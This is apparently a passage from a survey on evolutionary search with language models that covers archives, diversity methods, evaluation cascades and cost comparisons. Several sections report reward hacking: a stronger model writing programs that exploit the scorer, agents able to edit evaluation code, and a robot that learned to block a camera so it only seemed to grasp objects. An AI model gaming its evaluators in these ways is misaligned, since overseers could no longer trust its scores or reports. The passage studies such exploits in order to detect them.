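The filter never improved the best valid score. The paper's text says the filter helped the stronger model, but the figures show a tie at best. Reviewing the code used tokens, and the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs with the filter on. Two runs per setting are too few to tell whether the lower scores were due to chance.

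The filter did help identify the winner. Without it, the stronger model's highest recorded score was above 10 billion, and the researchers had to discard every score over 3 to find the best valid program. No valid program can score over 3 because the circles can't cover more than the area of the square, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Many research problems have no known limit like this, and even here the cutoff would have missed an exploit that scored 2.7.

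Oved and colleagues found no exploits among the winners of 120 circle-packing runs. Vesper's agents can edit files in a workspace that includes the evaluation code, which may have given them more ways to cheat. The smaller model had the same access and none of its programs were flagged, which supports the paper's conclusion that this kind of check is more necessary for stronger models. The paper doesn't report how many flags were wrong, so the filter may have removed some unusual but legitimate programs.

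### Why drug discovery is the clearest case

Drug researchers know that their fast predictors are often wrong, and they can test only a few molecules in the laboratory. For example, Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on variants close to a natural fluorescent protein, using measurements other researchers had already made, and let it guide a search. As the search moved further from that protein, the predicted scores rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

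*In silico docking yields small molecule negative allosteric modulators* describes a typical sequence of checks. To find molecules that act on Frizzled 7, a receptor protein, the researchers scored nearly 12 million library entries using docking, a calculation of how well a molecule fits a protein. They inspected the top 500 by eye for artifacts and inflated scores, bought 22 and tested them in cells. After one worked, they searched another library for similar molecules, tested 11 more and found a second hit.

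*Application of In Silico Filtering and Isothermal Titration Calorimetry* describes a search for drugs that block MDM2, a protein involved in some cancers. The researchers grouped the 20,000 highest-scoring molecules into about 1,000 clusters of similar molecules, reviewed the top 500 clusters by hand and chose about 130 molecules for the first laboratory tests. Clustering makes it harder for one large family of molecules with inflated scores to fill the list.

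Neither project needed an archive during the search because both started from large libraries of existing molecules. An evolutionary search creates its own candidates, and if they all end up alike, clustering them afterward can't make them more varied.

### High scorers that are far enough apart

Jiralerspong and colleagues write the goal of choosing a varied set for the laboratory as an optimization problem:

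maximize (1/k) × [exp(Φ(x₁)) + … + exp(Φ(xₖ))], with d(xᵢ, xⱼ) > δ for every pair

Here Φ is the predictor's score, k is the number of candidates to choose, d is the distance between two candidates and δ is the smallest distance allowed. The exponential gives the highest scorers extra weight. Researchers also want candidates that differ from the predictor's training data.

A simple way to approximate this is to go down the list from the highest score and take each candidate that is far enough from all those already chosen. Suppose five candidates score 9.0, 8.9, 8.8, 7.5 and 6.0, and the first three are near-copies. To fill three places, this method takes 9.0, 7.5 and 6.0. Their average score is 7.5, compared with 8.9 for the top three, but the selection doesn't depend on one idea. The method can also miss the best set. If the 8.9 and 8.8 were each close to the 9.0 but far from each other,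 taking the 9.0 first would exclude both.

The minimum distance should be based on how far apart two candidates must be for the predictor's errors on them to be unrelated. A distance that is too small lets in near-copies, and one that is too large forces in poor candidates.

Some methods get variety by generating candidates with probability proportional to exp(Φ), but Jiralerspong and colleagues argue that this can produce too much variety. Suppose the best protein sequence has a weight, exp(Φ), of 22,000, and adding four amino acids gives 160,000 longer sequences with a weight of 1 each. A generator that has reached the best sequence would stop there only about 12% of the time.

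### EvoDiverse

EvoDiverse is designed to keep an evolutionary search varied without using cells. Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, adapted it from parallel tempering, a method for simulating physical systems at several temperatures at once. EvoDiverse runs a "cold" population with strong selection and a "hot" one with weak selection. In the molecule experiments, a candidate's chance of surviving was proportional to its score raised to the power 0.8 in the cold population and 0.2 in the hot one. In the cold population, a molecule that scored 0.8 was therefore about three times as likely to survive as one that scored 0.2, but in the hot population it was only 1.3 times as likely.

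Every few rounds, the method proposes swapping randomly paired candidates between the hot and cold populations. It always accepts a swap that moves the better candidate into the cold population. It accepts the opposite swap with a probability that falls as the score difference grows. Promising candidates from the hot population can then be refined further, while the cold population's high scorers rarely take over the hot one.

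Wang and colleagues tested EvoDiverse on finding molecules that block a protein, finding equations that fit scientific data, and packing circles into a square. For molecules, they compared it with MOLLEO, the single-population method it builds on. Each method had 10,000 calls to a predictor of how well a molecule blocks the target. On the protein JNK3, EvoDiverse ended with about 90 diverse molecules and MOLLEO with about 50.

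This count has no minimum score, so it measures variety and not quality. EvoDiverse also has two populations of 120 molecules where MOLLEO has one, so if the count covers both, part of the increase comes from having more molecules to choose from. The similarity rule is also loose, because it accepts any molecule whose average similarity to those already chosen is below 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. A molecule with a similarity of 0.9 to one chosen molecule and 0.3 to eight others averages 0.37, so it would pass despite being nearly a copy of the first.

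The table compares the ten best diverse molecules from each method, averaged over three runs. GSK3β is a second target protein.

| Measure | Source of the measure | MOLLEO | EvoDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted activity, JNK3 | predictor that guided the search | 0.66 ± 0.06 | 0.74 ± 0.04 |
| Predicted activity, GSK3β | predictor that guided the search | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 0.82 ± 0.03 |
| Docking, JNK3 (lower is better) | separate calculation | −7.53 ± 0.80 | −7.83 ± 0.08 |
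| Docking, GSK3β (lower is better) | separate calculation | −8.89 ± 0.20 | −9.10 ± 0.38 |

Only the docking scores come from a second check. They favor EvoDiverse slightly, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On GSK3β, two populations that never exchanged molecules scored even better, at −9.37. Docking is also a calculation with its own errors, which is why the Frizzled 7 team inspected its top 500 by eye. Wang and colleagues did no laboratory tests and say they are still needed.

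Wang and colleagues also argue that EvoDiverse didn't game the predictor, because its molecules scored well for drug-likeness, which the search didn't optimize. For JNK3, though, its ten best diverse molecules averaged only 0.21 on that scale, compared with 0.17 for MOLLEO. Elsewhere, they use 0.5 as the minimum for a drug-like molecule.

The scores on the other problems also come from the evaluators that guided or ranked the search. The best equations for physics problems scored 0.41 in accuracy, against 0.28 for an existing method. In circle packing, where the score is calculated exactly, EvoDiverse reached 2.546 and an ordinary evolutionary search reached 2.499. So there is good evidence that EvoDiverse produces variety without lowering scores, but little evidence yet that this variety leads to more successful experiments.

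### 10,000 cheap scores and 20 expensive tests

Suppose a search has scored 10,000 molecules with a predictor that takes little compute, and the laboratory can test 20 of them in one batch. The molecules fall into 20 structural classes, which are the archive's cells. The 20 highest scorers all come from one class, and each has a 30% chance of working. The best molecule in each of the other 19 classes has a 10% chance. The table shows the probability of finding at least one molecule that works.

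| What is true of the top scorers | Test the top 20 | Test the best of each class | Test the top 10 and the best of 10 other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| They work or fail independently | 99.9% | 91% | 99% |
| They all work or all fail | 30% | 91% | 76% |
| They are all exploits | 0% | 86% | 65% |

The top 20 are the best choice if they work or fail independently, but a poor one if they share a flaw. Testing one molecule per class is better than the plan in the first row once the chance that exploits fill the top of the list exceeds about 10%. Splitting the tests gives up little if the predictor is sound and still leaves a good chance of success if it isn't.

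The last row is realistic because it matches the worst scheduling run in the audit by Oved and colleagues. But if the exploit had spread to 15 of the 20 classes, testing one molecule per class would succeed only 41% of the time instead of 86%.

Running the tests one at a time would also reduce the risk, since an early failure could reveal the exploit and leave most of the budget for other classes. If the archive has far more than 20 cells, the researcher still has to choose among the elites. Taking the 20 highest-scoring ones could bring back candidates that share an error, so it is safer to also require a minimum distance between the chosen elites.

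### When the second check steers the search

A second check that influences which candidates become parents is no longer independent of the search. *AI Finds A Way* describes an experiment by Claus Wilke and colleagues, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. They tested every mutant in a separate environment and discarded any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway because the organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received the test environment's inputs.

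A system can also learn to fool a human judge. The same paper describes a robot that was trained to grasp objects while a person judged its attempts through a camera. The robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

Vesper's filter is exposed to the same pressure. In the setting with the most flags, it caught an average of 92 programs per run. If the reviewing agent misses one exploit in 20, about five more would have got through. Vesper draws 70% of its parents from the top-scoring fifth of programs, so an exploit that passes review could have many descendants, all with code that resembles code the reviewer has already accepted. If the same reviewer checked only 20 finalists, one of them an exploit, it would have a 5% chance of missing that exploit, which would then have no descendants.

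Feedback can make this worse. When a program in Patel and Patel's system fails, for example by running out of time, the next prompt includes an explanation of the failure. This helps the language model fix ordinary errors, but explaining why a program was flagged as an exploit would show the model what the reviewer looks for.

It can still make sense to let a resource-intensive evaluator steer the search. In Janus, Liu and colleagues use lightweight predictors only to decide which candidates to send to the evaluator, and only candidates that pass its evaluation can become parents. Janus also sends a few candidates without ranking them, in case all the predictors misjudge the same kind of candidate. Across five engineering tasks, Janus needed 59.1% fewer resource-intensive evaluations on average to reach 99% of the improvement made by a search without predictors.

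This arrangement prevents a mistaken prediction from putting a bad candidate among the parents. But the search now maximizes the score from the compute-intensive evaluator, which was a simulation in all five tasks. A program that exploited a fault in the battery simulator would pass, and only a test on real batteries would reveal the problem.

A check can remain independent if researchers save it for the end and use it once. Patel and Patel submitted their final program once, along with the tuned conventional ranker, to the hidden test of a 2013 hotel-ranking competition. The program would have placed 20th out of 340 teams and the conventional ranker 30th. If they had submitted 50 versions and reported the best, the hidden test would have become another score to select on.

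## What archives cost compared with simpler search

Running a second check only at the end adds just a few tests to a search, but keeping an archive adds work in every round. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) points out that developers of evolutionary systems that write programs usually don't compare them with much simpler methods. Several studies from 2026 make that comparison, and in most of them a simple method does about as well as an archive.

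### Where the extra cost comes from

An archive spreads evaluations over many parents, most of which never lead to anything better. Suppose the best program is four changes away from the starting one, and the language model makes the right next change in one proposal out of ten. One search always edits its top scorer. Another gives each partly changed program its own cell and edits a random elite, as MAP-Elites does. The table shows how many proposals each search needs on average. In the last column, the archive also has 50 cells that hold irrelevant programs.

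| How the score behaves | Edits the top scorer | Edits a random elite | Edits a random elite, 50 irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change raises it | 40 | 100 | 2,100 |
| It stays below the start until the fourth change | 10,000 | 100 | 2,100 |

On the deceptive problem, where the score drops before it rises, a search that keeps only its top scorer discards every partly changed program, so it has to get all four changes right in one proposal. The archive needs far fewer proposals there, even with the irrelevant elites. When every change raises the score, the same archive needs up to 50 times as many proposals as the simpler search. With a better language model that makes the right change in half its proposals, editing the top scorer takes 16 proposals on the deceptive problem, while the archive takes 20 even without irrelevant elites.

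Archive entries also make prompts longer, because the model reads the example programs again for each proposal.

An evolutionary search can also take longer than independent sampling. It needs one round's scores before it can write the next round's prompts, while independent samples can all run at once. The Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks to run its rounds on SWE-bench, where every evaluation is a benchmark run.

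Finally, someone has to choose the archive's descriptor, cells, number of islands and migration rule, and perhaps choose them again for the next task. Gideoni and colleagues count tens of settings specific to a typical system of this kind, whereas independent sampling has none.

### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues tested two simple methods. In independent sampling, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same prompt repeatedly and kept the best program. In sequential conditioned sampling, they generated programs in generations of 20. From the second generation on, the prompt included three programs and their scores, drawn at random from the programs in the previous generation that had run without errors. The method restarted from scratch after ten generations. Neither method favored high-scoring programs before the final choice.

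They compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that uses an archive and islands and is designed to need few samples. All three used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert advice, and each had a budget of $20 per problem. The nine problems came from the AlphaEvolve paper. The table includes AlphaEvolve's results for reference, but its budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

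| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
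| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn problem | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

On two of the nine problems, ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and sequential sampling all found the same value. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost to it on five, while sequential sampling beat it on four and lost on three. Sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve were therefore about equally good, and independent sampling was somewhat worse than both.

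Gideoni and colleagues compared the methods on nine problems, but their evidence is limited because they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Running all three methods on one problem cost more than $70. They adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favor because it couldn't compete with the simple methods at its defaults. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

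The prompt mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, and the system found the best packing in all three runs with that prompt but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The simple methods did worse with the hints than without them. If a comparison gives each method its own prompt, its results may therefore reflect the prompts rather than the methods.

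Gideoni and colleagues also rewrote the uncertainty problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. Searching the original version had improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. On the new version, all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement about 20 times as large. None of the search methods they tested makes this kind of change itself, so a person has to do it.

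### Competitions and heuristics

Gideoni and colleagues found a similar pattern on two other kinds of task. On ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, each method had 24 hours and one graphics card per competition. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for Kaggle, on six of the ten, and independent sampling beat it on two. First attempts almost never worked, so both simple methods needed an extra step in which the model debugged each program until it ran, which shows that feedback from errors was clearly useful whether or not the archive helped.

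The other tasks required heuristics, programs that find good solutions to optimization problems too hard to solve exactly. With 50 programs per problem, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems. Gideoni and colleagues offer two possible reasons. ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits part of a file instead of rewriting it, which may be inefficient with such a small budget. It also generates programs one after another, so a poor early choice can affect all the later ones.

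### Agent scaffolds chosen for lucky scores

A scaffold is a program that arranges several calls to a language model to answer one question. Testing one typically costs $1 to $10, so the number of tests limits the search, and the cost of writing scaffolds hardly matters. Gideoni and colleagues compared three ways to design scaffolds for AIME, an American mathematics competition. Two were evolutionary systems, ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, and the third was independent sampling. Each search scored its scaffolds on the 30 questions from 2024, asking each question three times, and kept the best one. The final test used the 2025 questions.

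All three winners scored more than 10 points lower on the final test and did worse than a majority vote, which takes the model's most common answer from five or ten attempts at the same question. The majority vote's score fell by only about 5 points, probably because the 2025 questions were harder.

Luck can account for the rest. The paper's measurements for majority voting imply that a score based on three attempts per question has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about 5 points too high. When the researchers tested the winning scaffolds ten times per question, the 2024 scores fell and the difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling disappeared. A search with evaluations this noisy can gain little from a better way of choosing parents.

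Testing every scaffold thoroughly would be too expensive, because getting the standard deviation down to half a point would take more than 60 attempts per question, over 20 times the usual cost. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend an evaluation cascade, which tests every candidate briefly and retests only the best. For example, if a search produces 50 scaffolds, giving each one three attempts per question and the top ten another ten takes 250 rounds of testing, compared with 500 if every scaffold gets ten attempts.

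They also changed how they chose the final scaffold, because an average can favor an erratic one. For example, a scaffold that scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time has a higher average than one that always scores 20%. They instead estimated how likely a single run of one scaffold is to beat a single run of each of the others. With this measure and a cascade, independent sampling picked a scaffold that beat all those chosen without these steps and did about as well as a ten-way majority vote, a simple hand-designed method.

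A cascade also suits an archive, since the elites are an obvious group to retest. Like the methods for repairing archives that contain lucky solutions, it catches chance errors but not exploits.

### Counting tokens instead of proposals

Oved and colleagues counted the tokens used by each of the 600 searches in their audit. One proposal took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and the task, while one independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000. On average, a proposal used about six times as many tokens as a sample. Most of the difference comes from the prompt, which contains the program to edit and part of the archive, both of which grow during a run. A proposal also took 1.3 to 1.8 model calls on average, because of failed attempts and extra calls that some methods use to guide the search.

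Studies usually give evolution and independent sampling the same number of programs, but with the same number of tokens, sampling gets about six times as many attempts. The table shows evolution's best score divided by sampling's best score at equal tokens, after the exploits were removed. Each range covers OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. Oved and colleagues reran the mathematical tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the engineering tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

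| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | – |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | – |
| Data transfer | 0.99–1.05 | – | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | – | 1.15–1.25 |
| Request serving | 1.00 | – | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 combinations of method and task, and sampling was slightly ahead on a twelfth, data transfer with OpenEvolve. On the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues explain that editing a good program keeps improving the result for a long time on this problem, while on the others a fresh sample is almost as good.

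These margins are probably too low. The comparison stopped where the independent samples ran out, at about a fifth of what the evolutionary searches had used. By that point, doubling the number of samples barely helped on most tasks, while the evolutionary scores were still rising. Oved and colleagues therefore call their margins lower bounds.

A small percentage difference can also matter a lot. Evolution's 4% lead in circle packing is a sum of radii of about 2.636 against 2.535. The best packing before AlphaEvolve was 2.634, so that lead separates a record from a mediocre result. In data transfer, saving a few percent of the cost may be worth less than the time the search takes.

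Comparing by tokens instead of programs lowered evolution's average lead from 9% to 7% with GPT-5 mini and from 31% to 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The choice of model mattered far more. On data transfer, evolution had almost no lead with one model and a lead of more than 50% with the other. Oved and colleagues conclude that neither model's results establish how much the search helps.

Tokens are the right unit for comparing methods only when the language model uses most of the compute. Suppose one sample takes 1 unit of compute, one evolved proposal takes 6 and one evaluation takes E. A proposal and its evaluation then take (6 + E)/(1 + E) times as much compute as a sample and its evaluation. This ratio is 6 when evaluations take no compute, 1.8 when an evaluation takes 5 units and 1.1 when it takes 50. When each evaluation is a simulation that runs for many hours, the extra compute for longer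 prompts is negligible, and it is fair to compare methods at equal numbers of programs.

### One long run or many short ones

A budget of 8,000 programs can go to one run of 8,000 rounds, 40 runs of 200 rounds, or any split in between. Separate runs are a simple way to get variety, because programs can't spread from one run to another. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 40 runs per method and task to estimate the best score for each possible split.

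The best split between the number of runs and the rounds per run changed with the method, the task and the budget. For request serving with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds. In transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve stopped improving after 40 rounds, although part of its result came from an exploit.

The ranking of the methods also changed with the number of runs. On the data-transfer task, EvoX came last of the three with one run per method and first with the best of 40, while OpenEvolve fell from second to last. Papers in this field often report one to three runs, so they could easily name the wrong winner or credit an archive with a lead that came from a lucky run.

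### Keeping only the best program

Independent sampling has no memory. A search that remembers only its best program adds the least memory possible, and it turns out to be a strong competitor. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested such a method:

1. Show the model the best program so far and ask for 64 or 512 edited versions, all written independently.
2. Run and score each version.
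3. If the best new version scores at least as high as the current program, put it in that program's place.
4. Repeat.

The versions within a round don't depend on each other, so a model can generate them in parallel on several graphics cards. Beck and colleagues used open-weight models with 20 to 32 billion parameters on eight graphics cards. In circle packing, the method set a record among published results in under five hours, after 14 rounds of 512 programs. On Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, it beat AlphaEvolve's bound within 12 hours. On sums and differences of sets, it reached only about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score, and the other methods Beck and colleagues tried on that problem did no better.

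Beck and colleagues then tried three ways of adding variety to the search on Erdős's problem. The first edited several top-scoring programs instead of one. The second also edited the earlier programs least similar to those top scorers. The third kept 64 separate populations and merged them after four rounds. All three lowered performance. This comparison covers one problem with three runs per method, and Beck and colleagues say they weren't trying to use as few programs as possible.

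Always editing the top scorer selects for the score as strongly as possible. Beck and colleagues had to add checks to their evaluators after they saw programs exploiting them. Once the checks worked, the evaluators were nearly exact, and hard selection does the least harm under those conditions. The result is therefore weak evidence about a search guided by a language model's ratings.

A much larger comparison, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, used more than 3.1 million generated programs. The researchers started with a method that always edits the best program and added OpenEvolve's components to it one at a time. They did the same with the components of TTT-Discover's search, which treats the programs as a tree and favors branches it has explored less. This gave them 30 search methods, which they ran five times on every pairing of four language models with three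 mathematical problems.

For each method, the researchers estimated the probability of beating the simple baseline on at least 7 of the 12 combinations. The strongest method, which edited a random earlier program 20% of the time and the best program otherwise, had a 91% probability, but its advantage was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of methods tested. The complete OpenEvolve came last, at 3%. It probably also used more tokens, because every method got the same number of programs and OpenEvolve's prompts were longer.

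In this study, variety was most useful across search methods. The researchers simulated starting 12 searches with different methods, keeping five after the first quarter of a full run, two after the second and one after the third. This takes as much computation as five complete runs. It averaged 85.75% on the benchmark scores, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the simple baseline and 82.49% for five runs of one method picked at random. The early cuts work because early results help predict final ones. By the halfway point, the correlation between a run's current and final rank was above 0.7 for 11 of the 12 combinations.

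### What carries over to quality-diversity search

All of these studies use the archive to find one high scorer, so they don't measure the other purpose of quality-diversity search, which is to supply a range of good programs. Independent sampling could also supply a range if someone sorted 8,000 samples into cells afterward and kept the best in each, as the drug researchers did when they grouped molecules from a library. None of the studies compared such a set with a MAP-Elites archive, so it is unclear whether the set would be as varied.

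OpenEvolve's poor result in the harness comparison is weak evidence against MAP-Elites, because OpenEvolve took its parents mostly from a list of top scorers rather than the grid. MAP-Elites needs only one parent per proposal, so a version with a language model could also use much shorter prompts than OpenEvolve's.

Whatever the prompt contains, an archive still spreads evaluations over many parents and requires waiting between rounds. A larger archive spreads the evaluations more thinly, as the calculation with 50 irrelevant elites shows.

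The comparisons also leave out protection against a faulty score. With the same number of tokens, independent sampling examines about six times as many candidates, so it has more chances to hit an exploit. But its candidates have no descendants, so an exploit can't take over the pool. Sequential sampling is partly protected too, because it picks its examples at random from the programs that ran.

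### Problems where an archive pays

Archives have their clearest advantage on deceptive problems. *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity* (Feiden and Garcke, 2023) evolved small neural networks to steer through 100 random mazes on a six-by-six grid. As in Lehman and Stanley's mazes, the score measured closeness to the exit. The experiment was repeated six times, and each method got the same amount of experience in the maze.

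The table includes three versions of an evolution strategy that keeps five networks and repeatedly adjusts one of them slightly to raise its score, its novelty or both. Soft actor-critic is a standard reinforcement learning method. Voronoi-Elites is an archive without a grid, in which the two most similar networks compete whenever the archive is full.

| Method | Returned a solution | Found a solution at some point |
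|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 16.3% | 18.3% |
| Evolution strategy, score | 17.7% | 60.0% |
| Evolution strategy, novelty | 19.7% | 64.2% |
| Evolution strategy, both | 21.9% | 63.5% |
| MAP-Elites | 86.8–87.8% | 86.8–87.8% |
| Voronoi-Elites | 89.5–94.2% | 89.5–94.2% |

The second column shows that much of the archives' lead came from keeping the solutions they found. The evolution strategies found a solution in about 60% of the mazes, then lost most of these solutions by continuing to change the networks. Saving the best network would have closed more than half of the gap. The remaining gap, from about 60% to about 87%, is better evidence that the archive searched well.

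Feiden and Garcke didn't test a search that keeps editing its best network, so we can't tell from their table how far an archive beats the simplest alternative. *Objectives Are All You Need* gives archives a harder test on mazes, where its method used only parts of the score and beat MAP-Elites. Together, the two papers support keeping many different candidates on deceptive problems, but doing so may not require a descriptor.

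In their experiments, the archive that spread evaluations over fewer networks solved more mazes. Voronoi-Elites held only 72 networks and shrank to 20 every 20 generations, while the MAP-Elites grids had between 1,024 and 4,096 cells. The QD-score did not help in choosing between archives. Two versions of MAP-Elites solved the same share of mazes, though one had the lowest QD-score of all the archives and the other had the highest among the MAP-Elites versions.

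For some problems, MAP-Elites provably reaches good solutions in reasonable time. Suppose the task is to choose up to 10 of 100 data sources that together cover as many topics as possible. Each cell holds the best set found so far of a given size, from 0 to 10, and a mutation adds or removes each source with probability 1/100. The search starts from the empty set.

For an elite of any size below 10, adding the best set of 10 sources would close the whole gap to the best possible coverage, so at least one of those sources closes at least a tenth of the gap. After ten such additions, at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the gap remains, and the search covers at least 65% as many topics as the best set. Each addition requires picking the right elite (probability at least 1/11), adding the right source (1/100) and changing nothing else (0.37). The expected wait is therefore at most 2,975 evaluations per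 addition, or about 30,000 for all ten.

A search that keeps only its highest-scoring set can get stuck earlier, on ten sources that cover just over half as many topics as the best ten and that no single swap would improve. The archive avoids this because it also keeps smaller sets, which cover fewer topics, in their own cells, and the search can add different sources to them to reach a better set.

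However, someone who knows the structure of the problem can get the same guarantee with fewer evaluations, 955, by adding the most useful source at each step. The archive's guarantee also depended on a designer choosing a good descriptor, in this case the number of sources.

### Which tasks repay an archive

Whether editing earlier programs helps depends on how good a fresh sample already is. Evolution had a lot of room to improve on fresh samples in the Heilbronn problem, and almost none in request serving with GPT-5 mini. A researcher can usually distinguish these cases with a small trial, by drawing a few hundred independent samples, spending the same number of tokens on editing the best one, and comparing the results. Drawing more samples isn't enough, because sampling had nearly stopped improving on both problems, even though evolution found far better results on the Heilbronn problem.

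If editing does help, the next question is whether the score rises along the way. Solutions to packing problems often improve through repeated small adjustments, according to *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In contrast, when the task was placing language models on graphics cards, programs that always gave the next model to the least busy card soon stopped improving. Further progress required treating the task as packing items into bins. An archive can preserve a rough first attempt at such a new approach.

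Even in such cases a fixed archive may not be enough. On a signal-processing task, a strategy in the style of MAP-Elites improved quickly at first and then stalled, while EvoX kept improving by switching to parents that were good at different parts of the combined score. A researcher can check for local optima by running several searches that each keep only their best program. If the searches stall at different scores, the problem has local optima that an archive might help the search escape, but if they all reach the same score, an archive has little to add.

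Unusual candidates alone don't make a search succeed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks, including route planning and equation discovery, and collected 72,000 candidates. The novelty of a model's candidates did not predict the search's final result. The best predictor was how often the model improved on the best score so far, usually by a little. Novelty raised the chance of an improvement only when the candidates stayed close to good solutions.

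Their loop chose parents from the top fifth of the population and had no archive to protect unusual candidates, so novel ones were unlikely to survive long enough to become stepping stones. The result still fits the other comparisons. On tasks where following the score leads toward the best solutions, a model that reliably refines existing candidates does better than one that explores more widely.

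Slow or expensive evaluation strengthens the case for an archive, whereas high token costs weaken it. When an evaluator runs in seconds, sampling can make extra attempts with little added time, so an archive has to improve candidates enough to justify its longer prompts. When each evaluation takes hours or a laboratory experiment, the number of candidates is fixed, and even a small improvement in each one justifies using many more tokens. If the evaluator is also noisy, a cascade should take priority over the choice of search method, because the cascade improved the choice of scaffold while the search method made no measurable difference.

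The model is the least predictable factor. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave very different results on the same data-transfer task, even though both are small models from 2025. A stronger model can make several changes correctly at once, which reduces the need for stepping stones, but it may also be better at building on the programs in an archive. A researcher who switches models should therefore repeat the trial, and can stop the weaker searches after a quarter or half of the budget.
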